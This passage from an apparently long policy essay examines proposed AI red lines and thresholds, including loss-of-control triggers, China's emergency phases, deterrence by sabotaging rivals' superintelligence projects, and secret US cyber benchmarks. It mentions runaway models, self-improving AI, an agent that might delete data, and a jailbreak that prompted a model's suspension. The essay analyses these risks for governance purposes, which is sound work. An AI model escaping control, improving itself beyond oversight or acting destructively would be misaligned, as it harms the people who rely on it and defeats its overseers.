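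Some of the lines are fairly concrete, such as denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. Others would be very hard to apply. For example, one would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. Participants disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation, and several feared that waiting for quantifiable evidence would mean never acting.

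For loss of control, the summary proposes thresholds that would automatically tighten restrictions as a model's abilities grew and could signal when to slow or stop development. These thresholds are "yet to be defined". Participants noted that developers already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on the practice would look arbitrary.

Verification is the strongest part of the summary. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk, and licensed testers would check whether companies met them. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate. The Global Call, by contrast, leaves negotiators to decide who judges compliance and what happens to those who fail. But this proposal works country by country, so a developer could avoid a strict country's rules by not selling there.

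Participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for a treaty. For example, governments could start by writing red lines into their purchasing rules. Several participants wanted courts to extend existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker.

In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei also ranks a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement. He thinks it would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, and hardest to get a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop better versions of themselves.

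Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing this process from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War missile limits left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because satellites can count missile silos, while a government could hide a fast-improving model by delaying its release.

### China's four phases

China already has an emergency response system to which it could add thresholds for AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and official guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI.

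1. Prevention and preparedness: companies and officials reduce the risk and plan their response.
2. Monitoring and early warning: they watch for signs of an emergency.
3. Response and rescue: they contain it and limit the harm.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate what went wrong and revise their plans.

The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues want to build capability thresholds into the first two phases. Developers would announce their thresholds and safeguards during preparedness, then test models against them during monitoring. The law would require developers to have such a policy. Chinese companies have so far made only voluntary promises. None of the three that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had published the framework it promised.

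For the third phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending access to critically dangerous models and having data centres cut off the hardware that a runaway model would need. Their summary of these measures does not link either one to any of the four severity levels, so an official could classify an incident correctly and still have no rule on whether to shut the model down.

Chinese regulators have shown that they will act without an agreed threshold. In early 2026 many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The country's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data.

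Zhang and colleagues expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's SB 53. This is the best evidence in the proposals that Chinese and American officials could use the same scale. But a scale based on casualties and damage would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, so an agreement would also need a trigger for near misses, like the one in the escalation procedure that Gomez and colleagues tested.

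### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes much less goodwill. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, a name modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

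Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers already deter one another from trying to dominate by building superintelligence, whether or not anyone signs an agreement. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case. They could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training, move on to open attacks on the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this response should not make the attempt.

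The deterrent is weaker than its name suggests. A nuclear attacker has far more to lose than to gain, but a state pursuing an AI project could gain enormously and may lose only a data centre to sabotage. If the possible gain is worth 99 times the loss, the formula used earlier for tripwire forces implies that rivals need a 99 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. Threatening to bomb the data centre raises the possible loss, but also the risk of war.

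The trigger is unclear as well. The strategy's main concern is AI that takes over AI research and improves itself in a rapid loop. The Athens participants noted that such a loop has no obvious starting point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to spell out their ladder of escalation so that rivals don't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. That would clarify the response, but states would still have to agree on which projects justify it.

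Progress is also hard to see from outside. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. The strategy would address this through espionage and through inspections in which AI systems could help confirm what a project is doing without exposing its secrets. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the strategy acknowledges.

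Even good spies would raise many false alarms. Suppose one large project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flag 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so about two alarms in three would be false.

A state might attack anyway. Suppose sabotage costs it 10, including the risk of retaliation, while a rival's success would cost it 100. Waiting would reveal whether the alarm is real, but there is a chance q that the project will be out of reach by then. If the alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being real, waiting costs on average

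0.32 × [10(1 − q) + 100q].

Attacking at once means a loss of 10, which is the smaller loss whenever q is above roughly one in four. The state would then do better to attack, even if the alarm is probably false.

More accurate spying would protect ordinary projects, but states would still be tempted to attack at once. If spies flagged only 1 per cent of ordinary projects, about five in six alarms would be real, and attacking at once would have a lower expected loss whenever q was above about 2 per cent. Inspections would help more if they also gave a state confidence that it could still stop the project later.

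Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, though this could also make states more willing to consider attacking. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja still defend the approach in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics. They may be right that states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends. That is a good reason for rivals to talk to each other, but it doesn't give them a usable threshold.

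### What governments have announced

The United States and China have taken a first step. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

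The reported terms contain no threshold. They do not specify which incidents a government must disclose, how quickly, or what the other side should then do, so either government could stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking a stated rule. A channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If hundreds of AI agents attacked Chinese computers from an American company's servers, Beijing would urgently want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

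The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is an agreement between the US government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

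The accord's reported terms don't include a threshold either. An auditor might find that a company's controls are poor, but no finding would require the company to stop. KTVU reports that the pact three state legislators had requested earlier that month would have covered the pace of development itself, with independent third-party verification.

### A classified threshold

The US government, by contrast, keeps its threshold for cyber capabilities secret. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" and decide when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials.

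The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". That date could be well before the public gets the model, although news reports often describe the period as the month before release. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

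The wording explicitly classifies the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Either way, this is not a tripwire threshold as defined at the start, because the public can't see the level and the developer doesn't have to act when a model reaches it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

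The rules for taking part aren't classified, but the White House has not published them. The order doesn't require it to (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The rules reportedly cover closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

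Models with downloadable weights appear to be left out. The framework would therefore miss the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

While the government examines a model, the company must reportedly keep it in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. A developer that volunteers a model for review may therefore have to suspend much of its internal use for up to a month. This could be a useful precaution, since one of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

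### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government took its most drastic action that summer outside this process. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

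The order came seven weeks before the classified benchmark was due. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export control powers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of its kind. The executive order's promise about licensing did not prevent it, because that promise covers only what officials do under one section of the executive order.

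Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and considered the problem narrow. Outsiders could not establish who had raised the alarm. SiliconANGLE (2026) links the alarm to testers at Britain's AI Security Institute, who had reported "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work on almost any request. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department was reacting to a warning from Amazon.

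The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

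Obama's red line in Syria set a threshold but didn't state what the response would be. The Fable 5 order suspended the model without stating a threshold. Another developer could not have worked out from the order what would get its own model suspended, or what it would have to promise to get the model back. Customers who depended on Fable 5 had no warning.

The government had reason to act quickly and say little. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials feared, describing it would have helped attackers use it, and a long public procedure would have given them more time to do so. But without revealing how the jailbreak worked, officials could have announced the kind of ability that concerned them and the condition for restoring access.

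### What secrecy protects

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for a classified benchmark. Malicious actors could use detailed tests of hacking ability to evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold.

That second benefit shrinks with use, because developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and they learn something about the threshold from each answer. Suppose a company has its own hacking score from 0 to 100 that closely tracks the secret one. If it could submit a model at any score it liked, it could locate the threshold to within one point after seven yes-or-no answers. Officials have reportedly told companies to submit models that are close to launch, which should slow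 the learning because a company has few of those each year. The largest developers will still learn the most, while a small company submitting its first model will have to guess where the threshold is.

Nolan reports that opposing camps have criticised the secrecy. ARI, the advocacy group that criticised SB 53, wants stronger rules and objects that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears an arbitrary licensing system negotiated behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over so that others can question its decisions.

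A secret threshold barely commits the government to anything. Officials could raise it for a favoured company or lower it for one they dislike without anyone outside noticing. It also does little to influence developers before an incident. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets that he won't pay more than a certain price, but the bet gives him no advantage if the seller doesn't know about it.

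Exam boards deal with this by keeping the questions secret and publishing the pass mark. The government could likewise publish a description of the ability that makes a model "covered", along with the response and the time limit, and classify only the test tasks. Before testing a model, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full threshold document, so that a security-cleared inspector from outside the NSA could later check the document against it. Companies could still aim just below the published level, but without seeing the tasks.

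An international agreement needs at least that much openness, since China can't hold the United States to a threshold it has never seen. But the two governments wouldn't have to show each other their tests. They could agree on a public description of a dangerous ability, test the same model separately with their own secret tasks, and compare verdicts through the new channel. They could practise on models with downloadable weights, which both already have.
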